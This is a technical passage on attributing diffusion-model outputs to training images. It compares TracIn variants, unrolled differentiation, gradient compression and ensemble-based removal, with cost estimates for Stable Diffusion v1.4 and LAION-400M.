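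### Which checkpoints to use

If TracIn can use only one checkpoint, the last is a poor choice. Garima and colleagues computed TracIn at every training step of a small digit classifier and compared the scores with those from versions that need less compute. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last one did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients are small, so the scores become noisy. They recommend skipping the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and placing checkpoints most densely where the loss falls fastest.

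TracIn's results also depend on which checkpoint is used. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to search CIFAR-10 for images they had deliberately mislabelled, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. An attribution from one checkpoint could miss an image that mattered mainly at another stage of training.

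i1's main training stage used each image about six times on average, so six checkpoints would roughly meet TracIn's assumption that each image is used once between checkpoints. But the formula would underweight the images in i1's smaller datasets, which were used far more often. A developer who saved the data schedule could correct this by multiplying each dot product by the number of times the image was used since the previous checkpoint.

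### Learning rates and Adam

The learning-rate weights in TracIn come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient. Adam moves it by

$$\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k=-\eta_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\delta}$$

where $m_k$ and $v_k$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. A parameter whose gradients are usually small therefore takes larger steps than it would under SGD. To follow Adam, TracIn would have to divide each parameter's term in the dot product by $\sqrt{v_k}+\delta$.

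Dividing each parameter's term in the dot product by $\sqrt{v_k}$ can change the ranking. Suppose that $\sqrt{v_k}$ is 0.1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, and that the query's gradient is 0.1 for both. Image A has the gradient (0.1, 0) and image B has (0, 0.02). The plain dot products are 0.01 for A and 0.002 for B, so A ranks first, but the division changes them to 0.1 and 0.2, which puts B first.

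Garima and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation changes with the optimiser, but expect the checkpoint formula to keep the same form. The example suggests that this expectation is optimistic. The correction needs little storage, since $v_k$ has one number per parameter, or about 3.4 GB per checkpoint for Stable Diffusion v1.4 at single precision. A developer who didn't save $v_k$ could estimate it by running several hundred batches through the checkpoint without updating the parameters.

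### Why the last layer is not enough

Many TracIn experiments differentiate only the last layer of the network. In an image classifier, this layer turns a summary of the whole image into a score for each class. Its gradient for one image is the product $ba^\top$, so the dot product of two gradients is $(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b')$, which can be computed without forming the full matrices. Garima and colleagues found that TracIn, using the last layer alone, placed more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in the first fifth of its ranking.

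A denoising network has no equivalent layer. The last layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a small convolution that turns local features into predicted noise. It has about 11,500 weights, or 0.001 per cent of the total. The prompt enters much earlier, through the cross-attention layers. The sampler also feeds each prediction back into the network at the next step, so every layer affects the final picture many times. The last layer's gradient would take very little storage, but there is little reason to expect it to show which training images taught the model what a horse looks like.

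### How a random timestep changes the ranking

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, adapted TracIn to diffusion and found a problem that classifiers don't have. Their version, Diffusion-TracIn, tries to replay what happened in training. It averages the query's gradient over many noise draws, but for each training image it uses only the draw that the image actually received:

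$$\sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\;\bar g_i(\hat z)\cdot g_i(z)$$

Here $\bar g_i(\hat z)$ is the query's average gradient at checkpoint $i$, and $g_i(z)$ is the training image's gradient for its own timestep and noise. This needs one backward pass per training image at each checkpoint. At the earlier rate of 23.2 milliseconds per pass, five checkpoints and 400 million images would take about 1.5 GPU-years, compared with 74 GPU-years if each image used 50 draws of timestep and noise.

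This shortcut makes the score depend on chance, because the length of a gradient depends heavily on the timestep. Xie and colleagues found that gradients were longest at the noisier timesteps in a model trained on 10,000 paintings in two styles from ArtBench. At one checkpoint, they ranked 50 images by gradient length and found a correlation of 0.7 between the ranking and how close each image's timestep was to the one that would have given it the longest gradient. Models trained on other datasets also had a range of timesteps with unusually long gradients, though not always the same range. The researchers suspect this is related to how diffusion models learn structure at noisy timesteps and detail at clean ones, but they have no theory to explain it.

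They then took 500 paintings with scores near zero for some query and recalculated each score at the timestep with the largest gradient. The paintings moved an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 in the ranking by size of influence.

Two images and two parameters are enough to show the mechanism. The gradient of image A is (0.8, 0.6) and that of image B is (0.28, 0.96), both of length 1 and both at timestep 300. Then B draws timestep 900 instead, where gradients are five times as long, and its gradient becomes (1.4, 4.8). (In a real model the direction would change too.)

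| Training image | Score for a query with gradient (1, 0) | Score for a query with gradient (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A at timestep 300 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B at timestep 300 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| B at timestep 900 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

With both images at timestep 300, A comes first for both queries. After the redraw, B comes first for both, even though the second query's gradient points in the same direction as A's. An image with a very long gradient will rank near the top for any query whose gradient points even slightly in its direction. Xie and colleagues call such images generally influential. In one of their experiments, a picture of a nail on a white background ranked high for both a red building and a bottle.

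Replaying the draws also removes an advantage of using checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that full TracIn gives two identical training examples different scores because they are used at different training steps, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. In Diffusion-TracIn, two copies of one photograph can again receive quite different scores, because their timesteps were probably different.

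### Diffusion-ReTrac

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, Diffusion-ReTrac, scales every gradient to length 1 before comparing it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{g_{i,s}(\hat z)}{\lVert g_{i,s}(\hat z)\rVert}\right)\cdot\frac{g_i(z)}{\lVert g_i(z)\rVert}$$

The inner sum runs over the query's $n$ noise draws, so no single timestep can dominate the query's average either. In the example, B's score falls to 0.28 for the first query and 0.8 for the second, and A ranks first again.

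The query's average doesn't need many timesteps. Using 50 evenly spaced timesteps produced a ranking that correlated above 0.99 with the ranking from all 1,000, and took 28 seconds instead of 509. With a single fixed timestep, the correlation dropped to about 0.73.

To test whether normalising removed the generally influential images, Xie and colleagues took the top ten training images for each of 16 queries and counted how many of the 160 were distinct.

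| Dataset | Training images | Distinct images, Diffusion-TracIn | Distinct images, Diffusion-ReTrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 59% | 90% |
| CelebA (faces) | 100,000 | 31% | 96% |
| ArtBench, two styles | 10,000 | 29% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 73% | 86% |

The improvement is large, but a high percentage doesn't mean the images are the right ones, because picking 160 training images at random would also score close to 100 per cent. Some images may also really have influenced many outputs, especially in a dataset that contains only faces.

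Xie and colleagues also tested Diffusion-TracIn and Diffusion-ReTrac where the right answer was partly known, using a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Both methods traced generated zeros to the zeros in the training set. For generated aeroplanes, Diffusion-TracIn often ranked zeros at the top, and these zeros had timesteps at or near the ones with the longest gradients. Aeroplanes made up 84 per cent of Diffusion-TracIn's top 200 images and 95 per cent of Diffusion-ReTrac's, but 96 per cent of the training images were aeroplanes, so random picks would have done slightly better than either. The experiment shows that Diffusion-ReTrac's normalising removes an error, but it can't show that the method found the aeroplanes that influenced the output.

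A common test for attribution methods did not reveal the problem. It ranks training images by their influence on themselves, which should put outliers, in this case zeros, at the top. Of the 200 images that each method ranked highest, 88 per cent were zeros for Diffusion-TracIn and 84.5 per cent for Diffusion-ReTrac. Outliers tend to have long gradients, so a method that overrates long gradients does well at finding them.

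All these models were small and generated images of at most 128×128 pixels. Xie and colleagues leave latent diffusion models to future work.

### What normalising discards

Like TID's rescaling, Diffusion-ReTrac discards the part of a gradient's length that comes from the image itself. A possible side effect is that the method ranked some aeroplanes centred on black backgrounds high as sources of a handwritten zero.

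Xie and colleagues tried to keep the useful part by measuring every training image at the same timestep and using the differences in length to set how much to normalise each gradient. The results fell between those of the two methods, and the team did not find them convincing enough to adopt the approach. Averaging each training image over many draws would also remove the effect of chance. In the example, if both images use timesteps 300 and 900, A's gradient is as long as B's and A stays first. But this again requires 50 passes per image.

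Unlike TracIn's scores, normalised scores also don't add up, even approximately, to the total fall in the query's loss, so they are a weaker basis for dividing a payment.

The timestep effect may also not be entirely a bias. If training sampled timestep 900 for B, the large gradient moved the parameters more at that step. The error comes from using that step to represent all the other visits to B between checkpoints, when training sampled other timesteps. Over hundreds of visits the luck would average out, but i1 trained on a typical image about six times, so some images probably did affect the model more because of the timesteps sampled for them. A faithful history of the training run would include that luck, though an artist could reasonably object to being paid less because of it.

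### Recording influence during training

A developer who plans for attribution before training can record influence during training. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues do this in *MONTRAGE* while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a few pictures of particular objects or styles. They choose a set of prompts in advance. After each training step, the program computes a vector $V$ for each prompt by multiplying the prompt's encoded words by a weight matrix in the cross-attention layers. It then adds the size of the change in $V$ to a table entry for that prompt and the image used in the step. Updating $V$ takes very little time, whereas generating a picture after every step would take far too long.

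In *MONTRAGE Supplementary Material*, Brokman and colleagues report that the extra time is about 6 per cent of the customisation time. They then train a second model on the table to score pictures from other prompts, which adds 25 per cent for five concepts (each a single object or style) and 50 per cent for ten. Attributing a new picture takes a few milliseconds.

Brokman and colleagues tested the method on 101 everyday concepts, customising the model on five at a time and generating pictures that mixed two of them. MONTRAGE retrieved 77 per cent of the training images of the right concepts in its top ten. GenDataAttribution, which searches by image similarity after special training, retrieved 59 per cent, and D-TRAK 28 per cent. Like Concept-TRAK's retrieval tests, this doesn't measure the effect of removing training images. In a separate LDS test within single concepts, they retrained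 on halves of the data. MONTRAGE reached high accuracy for more of the customised models than its competitors, but had no clear advantage at lower accuracy thresholds.

The table records only the size of a change, so it can't show whether the change helped or hurt. $V$ depends on the prompt but not on the starting noise, so two pictures generated from the same prompt get the same scores. With Adam's usual settings, nine tenths of the running average $m_k$ comes from earlier steps, yet the table attributes the whole change to the current image. Such errors can average out over the 100 passes in these experiments.

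This approach probably wouldn't work for a large base model. All images in a batch receive the same credit, and Brokman and colleagues found that even batches of four needed more passes before the correct associations stood out. With i1's batches of 512 and about six visits per image, a table of credits for 1,000 prompts and 400 million images would be mostly noise, although its size, 1.6 TB, would be manageable.

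### Differentiating through the training run

TracIn counts what an image did to the query's loss at the moment of training, but ignores what later steps did to that change. Unrolled differentiation includes the later steps. It treats the entire training run as one long function of the images' weights and differentiates the final measured quantity $m$ with respect to the weight $w_j$ of each image. For SGD with batches $B_k$ of $b$ images,

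$$\frac{dm}{dw_j}=-\sum_{k:\,z_j\in B_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\Delta_{k+1}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_k,z_j),\qquad \Delta_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\Delta_{k+1}$$

The vector $\Delta$ is the query's gradient at the end of training, and the calculation propagates it backwards one step at a time. $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. TracIn would use the query's gradient at step $k$ in place of $\Delta_{k+1}$.

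In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so $\Delta$ shrinks by a tenth with each step back. After 50 steps, half a per cent remains. TracIn gave the 3 a positive score because it pulled on the parameter early in training. Unrolling over a long run would reduce that score to almost nothing, which matches the effect of removing the 3.

The calculation is difficult because it needs the parameters at every training step. Storing them for the 2 million steps of i1's main stage would take about 12 petabytes at half precision. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

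Their own method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, three in most of their experiments, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

and shrinks any shift left over from earlier segments by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, a direction with curvature 1 gets a multiplier of 1 and forgets earlier segments almost completely. A direction with curvature 0.001 gets about 10 and keeps 99 per cent of the earlier shift. An undamped influence function would multiply the gradient by 1,000 there, as if training had gone on long enough to reach the minimum. The formula behaves much like damping with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so the length of training supplies a value that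 users of influence functions otherwise have to guess.

Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints and EK-FAC curvature, and it reached a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on nearly every task. In networks trained for only three passes over the data, the case most relevant to web-scale models, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE can also attribute an output to one stage of a multi-stage training run, which would suit models such as i1 that train first on small images and then on large ones. It needs as much compute as an influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, or about 90 GPU-years for six checkpoints on LAION-400M. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and would take about 45 GPU-years. The experiments covered regression, classifiers and language models with up to 120 million parameters,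 but not diffusion models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact gradient. It saves a few training states and recomputes the others as it works backwards. One backward run scores every training image for one query and takes three to five times as much compute as training. On CIFAR-10, with a random 1 per cent of the images removed, the LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. *MAGIC* also predicted the size of the changes correctly, unlike the influence functions in the previous section.

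These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for diffusion models because Ilyas and Engstrom keep the same starting parameters and data order when they retrain, which removes the randomness that limits other methods. They ask what this particular model would have been like without a given image, which is arguably the right question for a copyright dispute. Accuracy falls as the share of training data removed grows towards 20 per cent, because the prediction is still linear.

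For a diffusion model, the gradient would include the timestep and noise drawn for each image, so there would be no need to average over 50 draws. The main stage of i1 took 383 hours, so one query would take roughly 1,150 to 1,900 hours on the same machine. That is less than the 3,000 hours estimated earlier for a sweep of per-image gradients. But many queries can share one sweep, while MAGIC has to start again for each query.

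The method also needs training to be smooth: a small change in an image's weight must change the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, which leaves out the influence of the images used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that $\Delta$ overflows over a full training run because nothing rescales it, and that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. If $\Delta$ grew by only 0.1 per cent per step, it would exceed the largest single-precision number in under 90,000 steps. Ilyas and Engstrom tested a small image classifier, a language model with 125 million parameters, and a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA.

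A newer approach shares the backward runs among queries. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) start each run from a weighted mixture of many queries' gradients and estimate the individual scores from a limited number of mixtures. Each run also needs an additional forward pass through training. Their method SPELL, which aims for the best LDS, was tested with 500 queries on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10 million parameters. It reached 0.34 with 50 runs and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 when every query had its own run. The corresponding scores for a language model with 92 million parameters were 0.39 and 0.55, compared with nearly 1. Using a tenth as many backward runs therefore lost more than 60 per cent of the LDS, and for a model like i1 each query's share would still be at least 115 hours.

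## Compressing, storing and comparing per-image gradients

To rank training images for a query, influence functions and TracIn take the dot product of the query's gradient with the gradient of every training image. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 and LAION-400M, this means comparing one vector of 860 million numbers with 400 million others. The ranking depends only on the dot products, so a much shorter vector can replace each gradient if the dot products stay nearly the same.

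### Random projection

The usual way to shorten gradients is to multiply all of them by the same random matrix $R$, which has $k$ rows and one column per parameter:

$$\phi(z)=R\,g(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient of image $z$. If the entries of $R$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, the dot product of two shortened vectors on average equals the dot product of the originals. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is $1/\sqrt k$, however many parameters the model has. At $k=32{,}768$, a common choice in work on diffusion models, this error is about 0.0055.

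Even an error this small matters in a large corpus. Among 400 million unrelated images, the largest error would be almost six times the typical one, so a few images would have an estimated dot product of about 0.03 with the query and would rank above an image whose true dot product is 0.02.

A gradient compressed to 32,768 numbers takes 131 KB at single precision, so 50,000 images need 6.55 GB and 400 million need 52 TB, compared with 690 petabytes for the full gradients. Reading 52 TB at 100 GB a second takes about nine minutes instead of 80 days. An H100 can compute the dot products for one query in about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than 11 minutes for the full gradients.

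### TRAK's procedure

Park and colleagues designed TRAK for classifiers, and random projection is one of its five steps:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. A classifier with two classes then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output.
2. Project each gradient to $k$ numbers.
3. Score the training examples with a standard formula for removing one example from a logistic regression.
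4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Set scores near zero to exactly zero and move the rest towards zero by the same amount, because each output usually depends on only a few examples.

The formula in the third step is

$$\tau_i=\phi(\hat z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,w_i$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients and $w_i$ is one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's correct class. An example that the classifier already gets right with 99 per cent confidence has a weight of only 0.01. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. It has $k$ rows and columns, so at $k=32{,}768$ it takes up 4.3 GB and is easy to invert.

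The last two steps are a problem for a web-scale model. The fourth requires extra training runs, although Park and colleagues note that checkpoints from a single run can replace them. The fifth requires retrained models to measure the LDS, which is used to choose the threshold. Skipping the fifth step does little harm if only the top of the ranking matters, because the step shifts all the large scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

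For $Q$ queries, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give TRAK's cost as

$$\text{compute}\sim(N+Q)\,M\,P+N\,Q\,k+k^3,\qquad\text{storage}\sim(N+Q)\,k+k^2$$

The three compute terms cover calculating the gradients, comparing them and inverting the matrix. Projection reduces storage and the compute needed for comparisons, but the developer still has to calculate every gradient, which takes at least 15 GPU-years for LAION-400M.

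The formula omits the computation needed to project the gradients. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, $R$ would take up 113 TB, so a program has to regenerate it piece by piece from a random seed. Multiplying one gradient by $R$ takes about $5.6\times10^{13}$ operations, or 0.06 seconds at an H100's peak speed. For 400 million images, this adds about nine GPU-months if the program averages each image's gradients over the noise draws before projecting. Projecting the gradients from all 50 draws separately gives the same average but takes about 36 GPU-years, more than twice the estimated time for computing the gradients.

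### How long the projected vectors need to be

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that the number of dimensions needed to preserve dot products grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. The lemma covers TracIn, which uses plain dot products. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that it doesn't cover influence functions, because projection also changes the curvature matrix that must be inverted.

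Without damping, a projection to $k$ dimensions can preserve the scores only if $k$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, meaning the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. If the matrix is built from one gradient per image, as in TRAK, its rank is typically close to the number of images. For LAION-400M, each projected vector would then need about 400 million numbers, almost half as many as the full gradient.

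With damping $\lambda$, the required length depends on the effective dimension instead:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

where the $s_j$ are the curvatures along the different directions. A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ counts as nearly 1, and one far below it as nearly 0. For curvatures of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 and a damping of 0.01, the rank is 4 but the effective dimension is about 2. Hu and colleagues report that real curvatures fall off quickly, which makes the effective dimension much smaller than the rank at moderate damping.

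The projection length and the damping therefore have to be chosen together, which may be why longer projections did not always improve accuracy in TRAK's experiments. Generated images add another error because part of a query's gradient can point in directions that no training gradient shares. That part has no effect on the true score, but projection mixes it with the rest. Longer projections reduce the resulting error, while the bound on it rises steeply as the damping decreases.

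*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a less encouraging condition that depends on the number of parameters. In its statistical model, making the vectors 100 times shorter can reduce the score of a truly influential example 100-fold but the scores of unrelated examples only 10-fold. If the vectors are too short, the scores of unrelated examples can obscure that of the influential one. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, a vector of 32,768 numbers is about 26,000 times shorter than the full gradient. If the same scaling applied, the scores of influential images would shrink about 26,000-fold and those of unrelated images only about 160-fold.

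Mlodozeniec and colleagues knew of no evidence on how $k$ should grow with the size of the network, and warned that in the worst case it must grow in proportion. They needed 32,768 numbers per image for a network with 38 million parameters, because the length significantly affected the results. If $k$ grew in proportion, Stable Diffusion v1.4 would need about 736,000 numbers per image. The vectors for LAION-400M would take up 1.2 petabytes, which a large company could store, but the matrix to invert would take up 2.2 TB and no longer fit on one GPU.

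### Rounding works, low-rank compression doesn't

Quantisation keeps every entry of the gradient but stores it less precisely. With 8 bits, each entry takes one byte and can have one of 256 values. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues quantised the query gradients like this, the ranking of the training images hardly changed. A gradient of Stable Diffusion v1.4 shrinks from 1.7 GB at half precision to 0.86 GB, so an 80 GB GPU could hold up to 93 query gradients instead of 46. The training gradients would still take up 340 petabytes.

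Projected gradients seem to be more sensitive to rounding. TRAK's software stores them at half precision by default, which made the results significantly worse for diffusion models. One likely reason is that TRAK builds and inverts its curvature matrix from gradients that are already rounded, and the inversion can magnify the errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead round the query's gradient after multiplying it by the inverse curvature.

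Earlier work on language models compressed gradients with singular value decomposition (SVD), which approximates a matrix by a sum of a few products of two vectors. If the gradient of a 1280×1280 layer is a single product $ba^\top$, the two vectors store its 1,638,400 entries exactly in 2,560 numbers. But a diffusion gradient is an average over noise draws, and each draw contributes different vectors. With the 250 draws that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used, even one product per draw would require 640,000 numbers. A short sum can't represent such a matrix well unless a few directions dominate it. They think this is probably why SVD changed the ranking much more than rounding did in their test.

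### Dot products without the gradients

A program can also compare two gradients without forming either of them. For a layer that processes the image at $T$ positions, the gradient is $\sum_t b_ta_t^\top$, and the dot product of two such gradients is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}(a_t\cdot a'_s)(b_t\cdot b'_s)$$

Liu and colleagues use this form in TID and show that it also works for convolutions, where $a_t$ is the input patch around position $t$. With K-FAC, the inverses of the two small curvature matrices go inside the dot products, one in each.

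How much computation this saves depends on the number of positions. For a 1280×1280 layer and a single position, the comparison takes about 2,560 multiplications instead of 1.6 million. Because the formula pairs every position in one image with every position in the other, the saving disappears at about 25 positions. With 256 positions, each pair of images takes about 168 million multiplications, and if there are many queries, it would be more efficient to form the training gradient once and compare it with all of them.

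Storing the vectors $a_t$ and $b_t$ has a similar limit. At 256 positions, the vectors for one noise draw take up 40 per cent as much space as the layer's gradient, but the vectors for fifty draws take up 20 times as much space as the averaged gradient.

TID can't average gradients across draws before comparing them, because it squares the comparison at each draw. If an image scores 1 at one draw and −1 at another, the average of the squares is 1, but averaging before squaring gives 0. The cache for CIFAR-10 at 32 draws therefore reaches petabyte size. That is hundreds of megabytes per image per draw, in the same range as the full gradient of the 100-million-parameter model. Random projection to 32,768 numbers per draw would reduce the cache to about 210 GB, but Liu and colleagues avoid it because it distorts the scores.

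### Fewer parameters, or a projection for each layer

Computing gradients for only some of the parameters also saves space. For a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 tuned with LoRA, the gradients at ten timesteps take 30 MB per image, about a thousandth of the space that gradients for the whole network would take.

For the original training images, which LoRA gradients can't trace, one could store only the gradients of the key and value maps, the parts of the cross-attention layers that read the prompt. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 these maps have about 19 million parameters, or 2 per cent of the total. Their gradients would still take 15 petabytes for LAION-400M at half precision. A ranking based on them would also ignore what the model learned from an image in its other layers, which could include much of its knowledge of texture and composition.

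LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models, keeps all the linear layers but projects the two sides of each gradient separately. With small random matrices $R_a$ and $R_b$, a layer's compressed gradient is

$$\sum_t (R_b\,b_t)(R_a\,a_t)^\top$$

If both matrices reduce 1,280 numbers to 64, the result has 4,096 entries. The two matrices together contain about 164,000 numbers, while a dense projection of the same layer to the same length would need 6.7 billion. The program never forms the full gradient, and it can add up the small results over positions and noise draws. This should make the method suitable for diffusion models, unlike SVD. GraSS, a 2025 method, saves further work by discarding most of the entries and applying a sparse (mostly zero) random matrix to the rest.

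Hu and colleagues prove that projecting the two sides separately can preserve influence scores if each side is long enough for its effective dimension, but the result is longer than an ordinary projection's. By their bounds, halving the error requires four times the length on each side, so 16 times as many entries in total, compared with four times as many for an ordinary projection.

### DMin

Lin and colleagues built DMin to make attribution feasible for diffusion models with billions of parameters. Its score is a form of TracIn that uses one checkpoint and no curvature matrix, and it is computed at each timestep from gradients scaled to length 1.

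DMin compresses each gradient with a procedure that needs much less computation and memory than a dense random matrix. It pads the gradient with zeros until its length is a multiple of the target length $v$, shuffles the entries in a fixed random order, and multiplies each one by +1 or −1 at random. It then divides the entries into $v$ groups and sums each group. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, while a dense matrix takes $v$ of each. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the shuffling order and signs take up less than 8 GB, compared with 29 TB for a dense matrix at $v=4{,}096$.

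For example, suppose two gradients are (2, 3, 4, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 0) after shuffling. Their dot product is 19. With the signs (+, −, −, +), they become (2, −3, −4, 1) and (2, −1, −3, 0). Adding adjacent pairs of entries gives (−1, −3) and (1, −3), whose dot product is 8. Other choices of signs give 14, 24 or 30, and the average over all choices is exactly 19. With thousands of groups instead of two, a single choice of signs usually gives a dot product close to the average.

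Lin and colleagues tested three text-to-image setups on 9,288 image-prompt pairs: Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both tuned with LoRA, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with gradients for all 2 billion parameters. The table shows results for the full-gradient setup at five timesteps. The last two columns give the share of the top five training images that came from the same subset as the query's prompt.

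| Numbers per timestep | Storage per image | Storage for all images | Time to compare a query with all images | Flowers | Lego sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 80 KB | 726 MB | 9.9 s | 95% | 55% |
| 65,536 | 1.25 MB | 11.3 GB | 18.9 s | 96% | 58% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 MB | 181 GB | 101 s | 96% | 56% |
| Uncompressed | 37.4 GB | 339 TB | not tested | not tested | not tested |

To search faster, DMin can build an index that links each compressed gradient to others close to it. A search follows these links towards the query and examines only a small part of the collection. With gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers per timestep, DMin found the top five images in 0.009 seconds and the top 100 in 0.13 seconds. Part of the speed-up probably comes from a slow baseline, which took about ten seconds even though a GPU can read 726 MB from its memory in a fraction of a second. For 400 million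 images, the compressed gradients would take about 33 TB, so the index would have to be spread over many machines or kept on disk.

The compression loses little accuracy in this test. Lin and colleagues could also run the method uncompressed on the LoRA version of Stable Diffusion v1.4, where 89 per cent of the top five pictures were of flowers, compared with 87 per cent when they kept 4,096 numbers per timestep. Without normalising the gradients, the share fell to 13 per cent. But on a small model of handwritten digits, the corresponding top-five score was 44 per cent with 4,096 numbers and 80 per cent with 65,536. The right number to keep therefore depends on the model and on how fine the distinctions are.

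Retraining such large models was impractical, so the test measures only whether the top images belong to the right subset. Flowers, Lego boxes and trading cards look very different from each other, so success on this test is little evidence that DMin could search a web-scale corpus, which may contain millions of flower pictures, and find the few that influenced a particular generated flower.

Some results also suggest that the test is a poor measure of influence. On Lego sets, with the LoRA version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the approximate index scored 73 per cent, while the exact comparison it approximates scored 60. A search based on CLIP, a model that compares images by their content, found no flower pictures in its top 100 for flower queries, while random selection found one. CLIP recognises flowers well, so that baseline may have been faulty.

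Lin and colleagues write in the main text that they fine-tuned all of the largest model's parameters on the 9,288 pairs, but in the appendix they describe it as having had no additional fine-tuning. If the appendix is right, most of these images may never have influenced the model, and the high scores would show only that similar images have similar gradients.

### Two working orders

Compression helps both when many queries share one sweep of the corpus, which is called query batching, and when the training gradients are stored in advance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used query batching in all their K-FAC experiments. Before each sweep, they multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and rounded the result to 8 bits so that more queries would fit in memory.

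For queries that keep arriving, one suggestion is to store compressed training gradients already multiplied by the inverse curvature. The inverse is symmetric, so the program could apply it to the query's gradient instead, saving 400 million multiplications and letting the developer change the damping later.

Query batching works well for a lawsuit or a one-off investigation. The $260,000 sweep of LAION-400M costs about $2,800 per query when each GPU holds 93 full-length query gradients. Query batching also needs no large gradient store and adds no projection error to the scores.

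A platform that attributes every image needs the stored gradients. At 50 draws, computing the query's gradient takes a little over a second and costs less than a tenth of a cent. Reading 52 TB of projected gradients takes nine minutes at 100 GB a second, but thousands of queries can share one read, or the platform can spread the data over many machines. The gradient sweep over the training set is still the main expense, and the platform has to repeat it whenever it updates the model. If each version of the model served 26 million attributed images, the sweep would add one cent per image.

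## Simulating removal with ensembles, unlearning and data groups

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing an image without changing the trained model. Another approach is to change the model and measure the effect directly. This requires no per-image gradients, but it does require producing the changed model, and a corpus such as LAION-400M contains 400 million candidates for removal.

### Ensembles with removable members

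Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, train an ensemble of diffusion models on different subsets of the data. At each denoising step, the ensemble averages its members' noise predictions. To simulate removing a training image, they exclude every member trained on that image and generate the query image again from the same noise.

Each image gets a unique code of $n$ bits, $h$ of them ones, and ensemble member $i$ trains on the images with a 1 in position $i$. With four members and two ones, there are six possible codes. An image with the code 1100 is used to train members 1 and 2, so removing it means dropping those members and keeping 3 and 4. Member 3 was also trained on the image with the code 1010, so that image is still represented. Because the codes are unique and have the same number of ones, removing one image always leaves at least one member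 trained on each of the others.

The number of possible codes grows quickly with their length. There are 601 million 32-bit codes with 16 ones, enough to give each image in LAION-400M its own. Dai and Gifford estimate that an ensemble multiplies the resources for training and generation by 10 to 50. The developer has to choose the ensemble before training starts, and generating any picture then takes 32 networks, even if no one needs its attribution.

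Generating the query again for each of 400 million removals would be impossible, so Dai and Gifford use a linear approximation. They treat the picture as a function of each member's weight in the average and compute its derivative with respect to each weight. Switching off 16 of 32 members lowers their weights from 1/32 to 0 and raises the others from 1/32 to 1/16. The estimated change in the picture is a sum of 32 derivatives, each divided by 32 and added or subtracted according to the removed image's code. The program has to store only the codes, which take up 1.6 GB for LAION-400M.

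But such short codes can't separate all the images. For any image in LAION-400M, about 170 others would share 15 of the 16 ones in its code. Removing any of these would switch off nearly the same members as removing the original, and so produce nearly the same picture, whatever the images show. Dai and Gifford prove that keeping the rest of the data equally represented after each removal requires at least as many members as images.

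They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with seven members and one code for each of seven digits. Switching off the members trained on the digit in the picture turned the picture into a different digit 93 per cent of the time. Switching off those trained on some other digit also changed the digit 43 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because only four members were left. In larger experiments with one code per image, the researchers saw no clear reason why the top-ranked images should be influential, and some of these ranked high for several unrelated outputs.

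A follow-up, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), reports that images generated by diffusion models become harder to attribute as the training set grows, and that some can't be attributed to any single source.

### Unlearning the query

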